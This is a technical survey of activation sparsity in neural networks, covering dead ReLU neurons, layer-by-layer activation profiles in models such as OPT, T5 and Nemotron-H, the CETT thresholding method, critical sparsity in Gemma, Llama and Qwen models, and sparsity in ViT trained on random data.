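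The difference between the first and last layers developed during training. On the first batch, 97.0% of neurons in the first layer and 87.5% of those in the last layer fired. By the end of training, 83.8% of the first layer's neurons had gone from active to unused. In the last layer, only 3.8% had gone from active to unused, and 12.2% had gone from unused to active.

In this model, the learning rate (the size of the updates) peaked within the first 8,000 steps, but very few neurons switched off in that period, and the sharp drop in active neurons came afterwards. This timing doesn't fit well with a common explanation for dead ReLU neurons, which is that one unusually large update pushes a neuron's weights to where its input is always negative. Its output is then zero, so it receives no gradient that could reactivate it. Some neurons also switched back on, which shows that a silent neuron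 can recover, since changes in earlier layers alter its input even if its own weights stay the same.

### Removing the unused neurons

Wild and Anderson then tested whether they could remove the neurons that had become inactive without reducing accuracy. After 50,000 of 1 million training steps, they ran one batch and held the neurons that didn't fire on it at zero for the rest of training. This removed about 30% of the model's neurons, with no statistical difference in accuracy. When they removed the same share at random, performance collapsed.

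Some neurons fire too rarely to show up in a batch of 8,192 tokens, so the mask probably removed these as well as dead ones. Removing them didn't affect average accuracy, but accuracy could still have dropped on a few unusual inputs.

In another experiment, Wild and Anderson trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the corresponding layer of an earlier run had ended up using. The first layer, for example, had 7,455 neurons instead of 32,768. The new model performed substantially worse, and it too left many neurons unused. Its first layer used 1,364 of the 7,455, or 18%, compared with 23% in the earlier run. The neurons that are idle at the end of training are therefore not simply surplus from the beginning. Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of randomly initialised neurons suit the features a layer learns, so a narrower layer has proportionally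 fewer good candidates.

The figures vary between training runs. The first layer used 13% of its neurons in the table above and 23% in this later run, although both runs used the standard settings. Its share ranged from 13% to 37% across four peak learning rates, but it was always the lowest of the six layers, and the last layer always used at least 88%. In a 14-layer version, however, the seventh layer also used very few neurons over a batch.

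### Continuous and binary-like features

To explain the differences between layers, Wild and Anderson describe two extreme ways of representing a token. In a continuous representation, every neuron has a nonzero value for every token, and the sizes of these values carry the information. In a binary representation, each neuron is either on or off, and the information is in which neurons are on. A binary signal carries less information per neuron, so this representation needs more neurons, and each should fire on few tokens.

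They place the first layer nearer the continuous extreme and the last two nearer the binary one. They base this on how often neurons fire within a sequence, excluding neurons that never fire in it. In the first layer, the median neuron fires on 13.5% of the tokens, and a neuron at the 90th percentile fires on 94.6%. In the last layer, the median neuron fires on 0.6% of the tokens, or about three out of 512, and a neuron at the 90th percentile fires on 6.9%.

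These counts fit the binary description of neurons but can't confirm it, because they record only whether a neuron fired. A neuron that fires on three tokens could have activations of 0.1, 2 and 15, each with a different meaning. Evidence for the binary description would have to show that a neuron's nonzero activations are close together, or that replacing them all with their average does little harm to the model's performance.

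### OPT, Llama and Falcon

The first comparison of larger models mainly shows the effect of the activation function. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) counted zero activations in three pretrained language models of about 7 billion parameters, using text from Wikipedia. OPT 6.7B, which uses ReLU, had more than 90% zeros in every layer and 97% on average. Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, averaged 1%, and Llama 7B, which uses SiLU, averaged 0%. Falcon's 1% is probably due to rounding, because GELU's output for a very negative input is close enough to zero that a computer can round it to zero.

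The Falcon and Llama profiles are therefore nearly flat, but they show little about how the layers differ. When Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the activation functions with ReLU and trained the models briefly, the share of zeros rose to 94% in Falcon and 62% in Llama. The inputs to the activation functions hardly changed during this training, so most of them were already negative in the original models, but a count of exact zeros missed them.

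Mirzadeh and colleagues also followed OPT 6.7B through longer texts. After 150 tokens, about half of its neurons had still not fired. If every neuron fired independently on 3% of tokens, only 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 1%, would still be unused. They conclude that the model reuses neurons from one token to the next. Reuse cannot explain the whole gap, because their random baseline assumes that all neurons in a layer fire equally often. OPT has many neurons that never fire on any text, and these also count as unused.

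### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens through OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The text included encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, legal documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead, meaning they never fired on any of this text. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often.

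Many of the neurons that did activate in the first half of the network responded to very few tokens. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if, for some group of at most five tokens, it fired at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared and the group accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, and each neuron's group usually consisted of variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Different layers covered mostly different tokens. No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000.

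Unexpectedly, more than 80% of these neurons had output weights that pointed away from the token that triggered them, so the "weather" neuron made "weather" less likely as the next word and promoted words such as "patterns" and "conditions". Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing information about the current token after using it.

Some selective neurons fired only at certain positions in the text, regardless of its content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered all 2,048 positions. A low firing rate alone wouldn't distinguish these neurons from token detectors.

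The OPT results partly contradict Wild and Anderson's. In OPT, the living neurons fired most rarely in the layers with the most dead neurons. In Wild and Anderson's six-layer model, the first layer had by far the most unused neurons, but the rest of its neurons fired on 31% of tokens on average. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle words and short phrases, which are few enough for many to have their own neurons, while later layers handle too many concepts for that. Wild and Anderson instead see the most specialised neurons in the last layers.

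Model size may explain some of this. In the smaller OPT models, the number of token detectors rises over the early layers and then falls, while the larger models have many from the first layer. A small model's first layer might therefore be less specialised than the layers soon after it. The simplest way to find out would be to make both sets of counts on the same model, which nobody has done yet.

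### What counts as dead

Studies that report dead neurons use different samples and sometimes different definitions. The table includes two newer models that Dewulf, Pai and colleagues examined in *Aurora* (2026) for neurons that had stopped learning.

| Model | Sample | A neuron is dead or unused if | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 409,600 tokens | it never fires | none |
| Six-layer ReLU model | 8,192 tokens | it never fires | 87% of the first layer, 4% of the last |
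| OPT 66B | over 20 million tokens | it never fires | over 70% in some early layers, none in the second half |
| Rnj-1 (8.3 billion parameters) | 1,000 steps of gradients on each of four datasets | its updates and activations are both very small | 1% overall, mostly in early layers |
| Laguna-XS.2, first layer | four datasets | as for Rnj-1 | 29% |

A small sample can miss neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one token in 100,000, as the least active in T5 did, the chance that it stays silent for 8,192 tokens is 92%. For 409,600 tokens the chance is 2%, and for 20 million it is practically zero. (This assumes that the firings are independent. Detecting a neuron that responds to a rare topic may take more text.) But sample size doesn't explain the contrast between T5 and the six-layer model. In T5's first encoder layer, 99% of neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens, so nearly all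 of them would have fired at least once even in the smaller sample.

Where a model applies normalisation seems to affect how many dead neurons it has. The OPT model with 350 million parameters has none, and it is the only one in the family that normalises after the attention and feed-forward layers instead of before them. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that small implementation choices can change what neurons do. But this is only one model, so other differences could be responsible, and T5 also has no dead neurons even though it normalises before its layers.

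The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also affect how many neurons are active. Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2 were trained with Muon, which evens out the strength of an update across directions but not across neurons. Dewulf and colleagues show that a neuron with unusually small gradients can keep getting small updates, and so may never start contributing. Both models use smooth activation functions, so dead neurons can't be found by counting zeros. Instead, the team called a neuron dead if its share of the updates to both the gate and the up-projection was under 1% of the average, and its typical activation was under 5% of the layer's median.

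By this definition, about 5,630 of Rnj-1's 524,288 neurons were dead. Almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so specialisation in one kind of text can't explain their inactivity. After the tenth layer, fewer than 0.1% of neurons in any layer were dead. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary dense first layer, the dead neurons were in that layer. The team found none in the model's small experts, whose matrices have a shape for which Muon does spread updates evenly.

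Dewulf and colleagues describe these results as preliminary because small updates to a neuron in a finished model might also mean that the neuron represents a stable feature and no longer needs to change. Some neurons in Rnj-1's later layers did have small updates but large activations, and the activation criterion excluded them from the count.

### Profiles of newer models

Recent papers give few layer-by-layer figures, partly because most current models use SiLU. An exception is Nemotron-H-8B, a squared-ReLU model with 52 blocks, numbered from 0, of which 24 are feed-forward layers. *BitSparse*, the source of the 92.7% average given earlier, also reports figures for seven individual layers. The figures below are the shares of active neurons in those layers, on average and in the densest of 256 sequences.

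| Block | 1 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 32 | 47 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.8% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 13.5% | 8.4% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Densest sequence | 3.3% | 7.7% | 4.6% | 15.9% | 9.8% | 6.2% | 12.1% |

Block 27, near the middle, is almost five times as dense as block 1. The last block's density varies most from text to text, and in one sequence it was nearly twice the block's average. *BitSparse* describes the model's sparsity as extremely consistent, which is true of the average over all layers but not of every layer. The counts were taken after the squaring step, which can turn very small positive values into zeros, so the unsquared activations may be slightly denser.

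In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated ReLU models with a penalty on large activations, which pushed sparsity above 99%. The models' first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked in the first half of the network. The number of active neurons varied even more between tokens than between layers, and the token with the most active neurons often had orders of magnitude more than the average token. Nearly all layer profiles average over tokens, which conceals this variation.

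*Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) compared two SiLU models with 2 billion parameters and 40 layers, one with layers of equal width and one whose layers narrowed until three-quarters of the way through and then widened again. The team ran about 253,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through both and counted an activation as active if its absolute value was above 0.1. In the equal-width model, some neurons were active far more often than others. The narrowed model spread its activity more evenly and had more active neurons per token, at every threshold they tried.

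The narrowed model, which was the denser one, also predicted text slightly better (a loss of 2.726, against 2.751). However, part of the difference in density could come from the scale of the activations, as with any fixed threshold, because Wu and colleagues don't rescale them before counting. Their comparison of evenness is more reliable, because they repeated it with the sizes of activations taken into account.

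### Why the profiles disagree

T5 and ViT are densest in their first and last layers, whereas Wild and Anderson's model is sparsest there, with 2.6% to 4.1% of neurons active per token in the first layer and the last two, and 6.4% to 7.1% in between. Nemotron-H and the models of Cetin and colleagues also begin with very sparse layers. OPT does too. Fewer neurons are alive in its early layers and the live ones fire less often, and by the formula above, both reduce the share active per token.

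The choice of measure can't explain the main disagreement, because Li and colleagues and Wild and Anderson both counted exact zeros per token after ReLU. Both teams also trained on the same collection of web text. The measure does affect other comparisons. For example, the last layer of the six-layer model is the second sparsest per token but the densest per batch.

Architecture and training task are more plausible causes. T5 is trained to fill in gaps, while the other language models are trained to predict the next token. T5's decoder also writes from left to right, yet its profile has the same dense ends as the encoder's, so the difference between reading a whole text at once and writing it from left to right does not explain T5's profile. The decoder does differ from the other models in receiving information from an encoder, but nobody has tested whether that matters. The next section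 adds a diffusion language model, LLaDA, from the study by Szatkowski and colleagues.

Depth and width could also contribute. In the six-layer model, the first layer and the last two make up half of the network, so its "ends" may correspond to a much larger part of T5. Its feed-forward layers are also more than ten times as wide as T5-Base's. Learning rate strongly affected how many neurons the first layer used over a batch, and Dewulf and colleagues' results suggest that the optimiser can too. Because all these factors differ between the models, separating their effects would require training the same architecture on the same text and changing one factor at a time, as Wild and Anderson did for learning rate, width and depth within their own model.

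For efficiency, these differences mean that a single sparsity target is likely to suit some layers badly, and which layers need a different target depends on the model. A model's average doesn't show which layers those are. T5-Base averages 2.7% but has a layer at 12.0%, and Nemotron-H averages 7.3% but has one at 13.5%.

### Small activations

In all these measures, activations of 0.001 and 10 count the same if both are above the cutoff. When 3% of a ReLU layer's neurons are active, the model might need all of them or only a third. Counts are even less informative for SiLU, because the model may still need the activations below 0.1, even if they make up a large share of the total.

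Small activations can matter together even if each is negligible. Suppose a layer has one activation of 10 and 10,000 activations of 0.05, and each neuron's output weight vector has length 1. If the small contributions point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 5, half that of the large contribution. If they all point in the same direction, their sum has a length of 500, even though the count of active neurons is the same.

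## Zeroing small activations and measuring the damage

Researchers can test whether a model needs its small activations by setting them to zero while it runs. They choose a rule for what counts as small, adjust it step by step to zero more activations, and measure the model's performance each time. The model's functional sparsity is the highest sparsity at which performance is still acceptable.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, skipped the weakest 70% of neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, a SiLU model, and its average score on a set of standard benchmarks fell by only about 1%. When they skipped 95%, the score fell by over 5%. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports a sharper drop in much smaller networks, including image classifiers, with performance staying nearly flat up to about 70% sparsity and then collapsing.

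### How CETT sets a threshold

Zhang and colleagues decide which neurons to skip with a measure called CETT (cumulative errors of tail truncation). It works as follows:

1. For each token, compute every neuron's output norm, the length of its contribution to the layer's output.
2. Choose a cutoff ε and collect the neurons with output norms below it. Call this set D.
3. Add up the contributions of the neurons in D, and divide the length of the sum by the length of the layer's whole output.
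4. Average the result over a sample text, and search for the largest ε that keeps this average within a chosen limit, such as 0.2.

If n_i is the contribution of neuron i, the third step is

$$\mathrm{CETT}(x) = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{i \in D} n_i \big\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{FFN}(x) \rVert}, \qquad D = \{\, i : \lVert n_i \rVert < \varepsilon \,\}$$

Sparsity is the share of neurons in D. Each layer has its own ε because output norms grow from the first layers to the last.

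CETT adds up contributions as vectors, so it accounts for whether small ones cancel. In the earlier example, a layer had one activation of 10 and 10,000 activations of 0.05. Skipping the small contributions gives a CETT of 0.45 if they point in unrelated directions, and almost 1 if they all point in one direction at right angles to the large contribution.

LLaMA-2 7B reached a CETT of 0.2 when about 70% of its neurons were skipped. If the neurons' contributions were random, with unrelated directions and sizes that follow a Laplace distribution, skipping 53% of them would give the same CETT. With Gaussian sizes, the figure would be 42%. The model's 70% is well above both, which suggests that a minority of neurons produces most of the output.

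Computing CETT requires every neuron's activation, so it measures sparsity but doesn't save any work.

### Calibrating CETT to a 1% rise in perplexity

Zhang and colleagues also trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters, identical except for their activation functions. In all four, performance began to fall faster at a CETT of about 0.2, so they proposed 0.2 as a general limit. Luo and colleagues instead set the limit for each model by its perplexity. Their measure, CETT-PPL-1%, is the sparsity at which perplexity on held-out text is 1% higher than with all neurons active.

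They use binary search to find the CETT value that raises perplexity by 1%. They start halfway between 0 and 1, search for the matching cutoff in each layer, and run the model with the weaker neurons skipped. If perplexity has risen by less than 1%, they try a higher value, and otherwise a lower one, until the range is very narrow. A 1% rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.01 in the loss, which is a quarter of the gap that Lomeli and colleagues found between their ReLU and SiLU models.

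Luo and colleagues chose the 1% tolerance by comparing three options on two groups of benchmarks. The table gives the average change over ten models, in percentage points.

| Rise in perplexity | Commonsense reasoning (54.8 with all neurons) | Reading comprehension (41.9 with all neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 5% | −0.5 | −2.2 |
| 10% | −0.5 | −3.6 |

They then compared CETT with three simpler rules: skipping only exact zeros (in the ReLU models), using one threshold for all layers, and using top-k with the same k in every layer. CETT gives every layer the same relative error, so the threshold and sparsity can differ between layers. At equal sparsity, CETT always had the lowest perplexity, and its benchmark scores were as good or better.

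This comparison changes both how neurons are ranked and how error is distributed across layers. The simpler rules rank neurons by gate activation, while CETT ranks them by output norm, which also depends on the up-projection and the output weights. CETT's advantage could therefore come from the better ranking, the equal errors across layers, or both. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the choice of rule made little difference when all the rules ranked the same activations by size, which suggests that CETT's advantage comes from the ranking. A fairer test would apply top-k to output norms.

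### Training data, activation function and shape

Luo and colleagues used CETT-PPL-1% to follow sparsity during training. They trained gated models of five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, each once with ReLU and once with SiLU. The activation ratio A changed with the number of training tokens D (in billions) as

$$A_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(D) = e^{-cD^{\alpha} + b} + A_0 \qquad\qquad A_{\mathrm{SiLU}}(D) = A_0 - \frac{c}{D^{\alpha}}$$

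where A₀ is the limit with unlimited data, and the other constants differ from model to model. The ReLU curve falls towards its limit and the SiLU curve rises towards it, so ReLU models become sparser with more data and SiLU models denser. For the models with 0.8 billion parameters, the fitted curves give these activation ratios:

| Training tokens | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10.0% | 32.6% |
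| 100 billion | 8.5% | 37.7% |
| Limit | 7.2% | 38.3% |

Sparsity fluctuates early in training, so the team calibrated the CETT value on the last five checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and used it for all earlier ones. The curves therefore show sparsity at a constant relative error in the layers. The increase in perplexity may have been more or less than 1% at earlier checkpoints.

The ReLU models had about a fifth as many active neurons as the SiLU models but did about as well. At 1.2 billion parameters, they scored 60.0 against 59.6 on commonsense reasoning and 53.2 against 54.8 on reading comprehension. Sparsity kept changing after the loss had almost stopped falling. Luo and colleagues suggest that neurons were still specialising at that stage, and that sparsity could help developers judge when training has converged.

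Sparsity also depended on the model's shape. Luo and colleagues trained nine ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters and different ratios of width (the length of a token's vector) to depth (the number of layers). The activation ratio rose linearly with the width-to-depth ratio up to about 114, so deeper and narrower models were sparser. Above that, it stayed around 8%. But very deep models trained unstably and had a higher loss, and the lowest losses came at width-to-depth ratios between 74 and 282. They therefore recommend a ratio near the bottom of that range. They acknowledge that their comparison doesn't account for the longer training time of deep models.

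They applied these findings to a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, trained on almost 800 billion tokens. Its reported sparsity of 93.5% is the limit that a fitted curve approaches with unlimited training data, but the curve is already within 0.1 percentage points of that limit at 800 billion tokens. The model generated 41.8 tokens per second with PowerInfer, a program that skips inactive neurons, and 10.2 with llama.cpp, which doesn't. Sparsity may not account for all of this 4.1-fold speedup, because the two programs differ in other ways.

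### Critical sparsity in released models

Luo and colleagues trained their own models, whereas Szatkowski and colleagues tested 13 released ones from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They applied the top-p rule with the same fraction p in every layer, repeated the test for a range of values, and recorded average accuracy on nine tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy:

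$$S_{\mathrm{crit}} = \max\,\{\, S : \mathrm{acc}(S) \ge 0.99 \cdot \mathrm{acc}(0) \,\}$$

The table gives critical sparsity for each vector in the pretrained models. "Input and intermediate" means the team sparsified both vectors at once. The last column covers the instruction-tuned versions, which had further training to follow users' requests.

| Model | Intermediate | Input | Gate | Up-projection | Input and intermediate | Intermediate, instruction-tuned |
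|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 29% | 23% | 33% | 35% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | 35% | 29% | 40% | 40% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 43% | 42% | 42% | 53% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 51% | 53% | 42% | 66% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 28% | 27% | 29% | 31% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 36% | 26% | 37% | 35% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 37% | 28% | 31% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47% | 42% | 17% | 29% | 37% | 44% |
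| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 41% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71% | 39% | 40% | 43% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 48% | 37% | 43% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 55% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 54% | 40% | 52% | 59% | 69% |

Every model tolerates the most sparsity in its intermediate vector, but zeroing other vectors can save more work. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing 52% of the intermediate activations lets the model skip only 17% of the feed-forward weights, because it affects one of the three matrices. Zeroing 28% of the gate activations affects two matrices and saves 19% of the weights, and zeroing 37% of the input saves 25%. If a predictor could perfectly identify which intermediate activations would be zeroed before they were computed, the model could skip 52% of the weights.

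Methods that use the gate are based on the assumption that its activation function makes it especially sparse. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the gate usually tolerates no more sparsity than the input, which is available earlier. They therefore recommend sparsifying the input and intermediate vectors together, which saves computation in all three matrices without a predictor. They suggest that the gate might do better in models above about 30 billion parameters. The gate tolerates slightly more sparsity than the input in Gemma 3 27B (53% against 51%), but much less in Qwen2.5 32B (40% against 54%).

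High tolerance for zeroing doesn't by itself show that a vector is sparse in any other sense. If the input entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the smallest 37% of them by magnitude contribute only about 3% of the vector's squared length, so almost any network that tolerates a little noise could work without them. For interpretability, this result shows only that the model can do the tested tasks without these values. The zeroed values may still carry information, and the remaining ones may not have readable meanings.

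### Instruction-tuned, reasoning, mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

Instruction tuning raised the larger Gemma models' tolerance for sparsity in the intermediate vector by about ten points. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the differences as consistent across architectures, but their Qwen2.5 figures are mixed. Four of the six Qwen2.5 models tolerated less sparsity in the intermediate vector after tuning, and the 3B model's tolerance fell by 11 points.

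To test reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, the team compared the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. The Thinking version was slightly more robust on grade-school mathematics, and moderate sparsity improved its score on a test of truthfulness, but its accuracy on general knowledge dropped faster than the Instruct version's. High sparsity made its outputs longer, and many hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Part of the measured damage therefore depends on that limit. The extra tokens also offset some of the computation saved on each token.

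The team also tested the experts inside mixture-of-experts models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, the experts tolerated about as much sparsity as dense models do, and some tolerated far more than the average in their layer. The average tolerated sparsity hardly changed from task to task, unlike in dense models. The smaller OLMoE-7B-A1B tolerated less sparsity but was equally stable across tasks. However, when Luo and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, both with 0.1 billion parameters, the dense model performed better, with lower perplexity at the same activation ratio.

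A diffusion language model starts from masked text and fills it in over many steps. Szatkowski and colleagues tested one such model, LLaDA-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B. Its critical sparsity averaged 68% on the intermediate vector, against 52% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the two averages come from different tasks. On three tasks used to test both models, LLaDA's critical sparsity was only slightly higher. The set of active neurons changed too much between steps for the model to reuse one step's selection in the next, except perhaps in the first few layers.

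As noted earlier, T5 is densest in its first and last layers. On a programming benchmark, those were LLaDA's sparsest layers, and its middle layers were slightly less sparse. Both models learn by filling in missing text, so that kind of training alone can't make the first and last layers dense. But the comparison is loose, because the T5 figures count exact zeros and the LLaDA figures come from top-p.

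### Does tolerance grow with model size?

Luo and colleagues conclude that a model's limiting sparsity barely depends on its size, while Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that tolerance grows with size. These are the activation ratios behind the first conclusion, again as fitted limits for unlimited data:

| Parameters | 0.1B | 0.2B | 0.4B | 0.8B | 1.2B | 2.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.1% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
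| SiLU | 40.9% | 39.0% | 38.5% | 38.3% | 38.2% | not trained |

To make the two sets of results easier to compare, the next table shows the change in sparsity for a tenfold increase in model size, based on the smallest and largest models in each group. For the released models, it uses critical sparsity on the intermediate vector.

| Models | Sizes | Change per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, ReLU | 0.1B to 1.2B | −1.6 points |
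| Luo and colleagues, SiLU | 0.1B to 1.2B | +2.5 points |
| Llama 3 | 1B to 8B | +8 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 32B | +11 points |
| Gemma 3 | 1B to 27B | +17 points |

The released models all use smooth activation functions, so the SiLU row is the relevant comparison. It shows a trend in the same direction, but a much smaller one. The model size ranges hardly overlap, so the difference could be because the trend is stronger in larger models.

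Luo and colleagues also used one training recipe and kept the ratio of width to depth between 48 and 56, whereas released models in one family can differ in shape and training data. Shape is unlikely to explain the rise in Gemma 3, because the ratio grows from 44 in the 1B model to 87 in the 27B model, and a higher ratio meant less sparsity in Luo and colleagues' ReLU models. Shape might explain why Qwen2.5 7B tolerates less sparsity than the 3B model, since the 7B model is much wider but has fewer layers (28 against 36).

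Limited training data could make larger models look sparser than they would eventually be. SiLU models become denser as they train, and Luo and colleagues found that larger models approach their limits more slowly. On their fitted curves, the activation ratios of the 0.1B and 1.2B models are 5.1 points apart after 10 billion tokens, 2.2 points apart after 100 billion, and 2.7 points apart at the limit. This could explain Gemma's 24-point rise only if models with tens of billions of parameters converged far more slowly than the small ones did.

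The team attributes the slower convergence to neurons specialising into groups, with the number of possible groupings growing extremely fast as neurons are added. This explanation is speculative, since training doesn't search through the groupings one by one.

The choice of measure may also explain some of the disagreement. Perplexity reflects every small change in the predicted probabilities, while accuracy on a multiple-choice question changes only if a different answer scores highest. If larger models score the right answer above the others by a wider margin, it takes a larger error to lower their accuracy, even if their perplexity rises as much as a small model's.

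Results from Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. In LLaMA-2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the relation between sparsity and CETT was similar at every size, so skipping a given share of neurons caused about the same relative error in small and large models. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models kept their accuracy at lower values of p, which remove more of each vector's total. Together, these results suggest that larger SiLU models may cope better with losing some activations, even if their activations are no more concentrated. ReLU models may differ, because when Zhang and colleagues switched the LLaMA-2 models to ReLU gates and trained them further, the larger ones were sparser at the same CETT. Li and colleagues had also found more sparsity in larger T5 models by counting zeros.

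Models trained to be sparse also favour an effect of size. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, trained models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters that keep only the largest activations entering each matrix. The larger the model, the smaller its disadvantage against a dense model of the same size. They fitted the loss for N parameters and sparsity S as

$$L(N, S) = E + \frac{A(S)}{N^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.10$$

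In this formula, a model ten times as large has a gap about 21% smaller. But α is the same for all levels of sparsity, which makes the gap shrink at every size, so the formula isn't independent evidence for models above 7 billion parameters. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) again found a narrowing gap in *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, and it hardly depended on the number of training tokens. When they sparsified existing dense models, the larger ones were more robust.

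Szatkowski and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the activations, which estimates how many independent directions they vary in. The effective rank divided by the length of the vector was lower in larger models, which the team interprets as greater redundancy. But the effective rank of a batch can't exceed its number of tokens. If the batches had fewer tokens than the vectors had entries, dividing by a longer vector would automatically lower the figure.

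Larger SiLU and GELU models probably tolerate more sparsity on accuracy tests, at least from about 1 to 30 billion parameters. Whether they also do so at a fixed rise in perplexity is unknown. The easiest way to find out would be to measure CETT-PPL-1% on the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and critical sparsity on Luo and colleagues' published checkpoints. If the Gemma models were equally sparse at every size, the difference in measures would explain the disagreement. If the larger ones were still sparser, the cause would have to be size or training. Separating those two would require training a new series of SiLU models from 0.1 to about 30 billion parameters, with the same data, the same width-to-depth ratio and several checkpoints each.

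### What a 99% average can hide

Critical sparsity is based on average accuracy across tasks, and tasks differ in how much sparsity they tolerate. With nine tasks and an average accuracy of 60%, the allowed average loss is 0.6 points, so one task could lose 5.4 points if the other eight stayed the same. In LLaDA, critical sparsity on the intermediate vector ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, to 83% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. Szatkowski and colleagues found that tasks with higher accuracy tended to tolerate more sparsity, but without a clear trend. They conclude that thresholds tuned on one text may not suit another task.

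*R-Sparse* (2025) reports per-task scores for a method that combines sparse activations with a compressed approximation of the weights. At 50% sparsity, Llama-2-7B's average score on eight tasks fell from 65.9 to 64.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 77.7 to 72.8, while its score on science questions rose by 0.1.

Correct guesses also mask some of the damage. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so random guessing scores about 50%. Luo and colleagues' ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 53.6%. If it kept 99% of that score, it would score 53.1% and lose 15% of its advantage over guessing. On harder tests, including short programming tasks and general knowledge, their models were too weak for sparsity to make a measurable difference.

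Small changes in the average can also be noise. Because the curves are nearly flat at moderate sparsity, a half-point shift in accuracy could add or subtract many points from the sparsity at which a model crosses 99%. Alanova, Kazistova and colleagues (2025), in *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible N:M Activation Sparsity*, found that some sparsified versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored up to 8% higher than the original on certain benchmarks. They suspect a regularising effect. Whatever the cause, a benchmark on which sparsity can raise scores by 8% is not precise enough to detect a 1% loss.

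Multiple-choice tests are also a poor guide to how well a model writes. Alanova and colleagues zeroed all but the 8 largest of every 16 neighbouring activations, in the attention layers as well as the feed-forward layers, and rescaled those that remained to restore the original variance. Over four models, the average score on four question-answering tasks fell by 3.3%. But on IFEval, which checks whether a model's text follows explicit instructions, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 29% (from 0.446 to 0.316) and Qwen2.5-7B's by 26%. Errors can build up in generated text because each word depends on the words before it, whereas a multiple-choice question mainly tests how the model reads a prompt. IFEval also demands exact compliance, which may make it sensitive to small errors. These tests zeroed more of the network than those of Szatkowski and colleagues, so the drop can't be assumed to be the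 same size when only feed-forward activations are zeroed.

Most of these measurements select active neurons separately for each token, but servers usually process several texts at once. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) tested TEAL, a method with preset thresholds, on four reasoning models when all texts in a batch had to share one selection of neurons. At a target of 50% sparsity, TEAL worked well for single texts, but average accuracy dropped by 58 to 68 points with shared selection. Combining activations from several texts changes their distribution, so thresholds tuned on single texts no longer produce the intended sparsity. Replacing the thresholds with a periodic top-k selection recovered much of the accuracy, which shows that the models could tolerate far more sharing than the first result suggests.

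## Where sparsity comes from: controlled training and theory

T5 and ViT end up with sparse activations even though their training objectives don't reward zero activations. The data may be the cause. If an image contains only a few of the things a network has learned to recognise, only a few neurons should respond to it, and sparsity would suggest that neurons have meanings. To test this, Li and colleagues trained ViT on data with nothing meaningful to learn.

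### Training on random data

The normal training data were 14 million labelled images from ImageNet-21k. For the tests, Li and colleagues gave the images random labels, replaced the images with random pixels, or generated new random pairs of images and labels throughout training.

| Training data | Active neurons | Compared with normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | under 10% in all 12 layers | first five layers sparser, the rest denser |
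| Random images | under 10% in all 12 layers | first four layers sparser, last few denser |
| Endless random images and labels | about 10% to 20% in some middle layers | first four layers sparser, middle layers much denser |

About 50% of neurons are active before training, so all three networks became much sparser. The random-image test removed meaningful labels too, because the labels were unrelated to the pixels. The endless data also ruled out memorisation, because no pair appeared twice.

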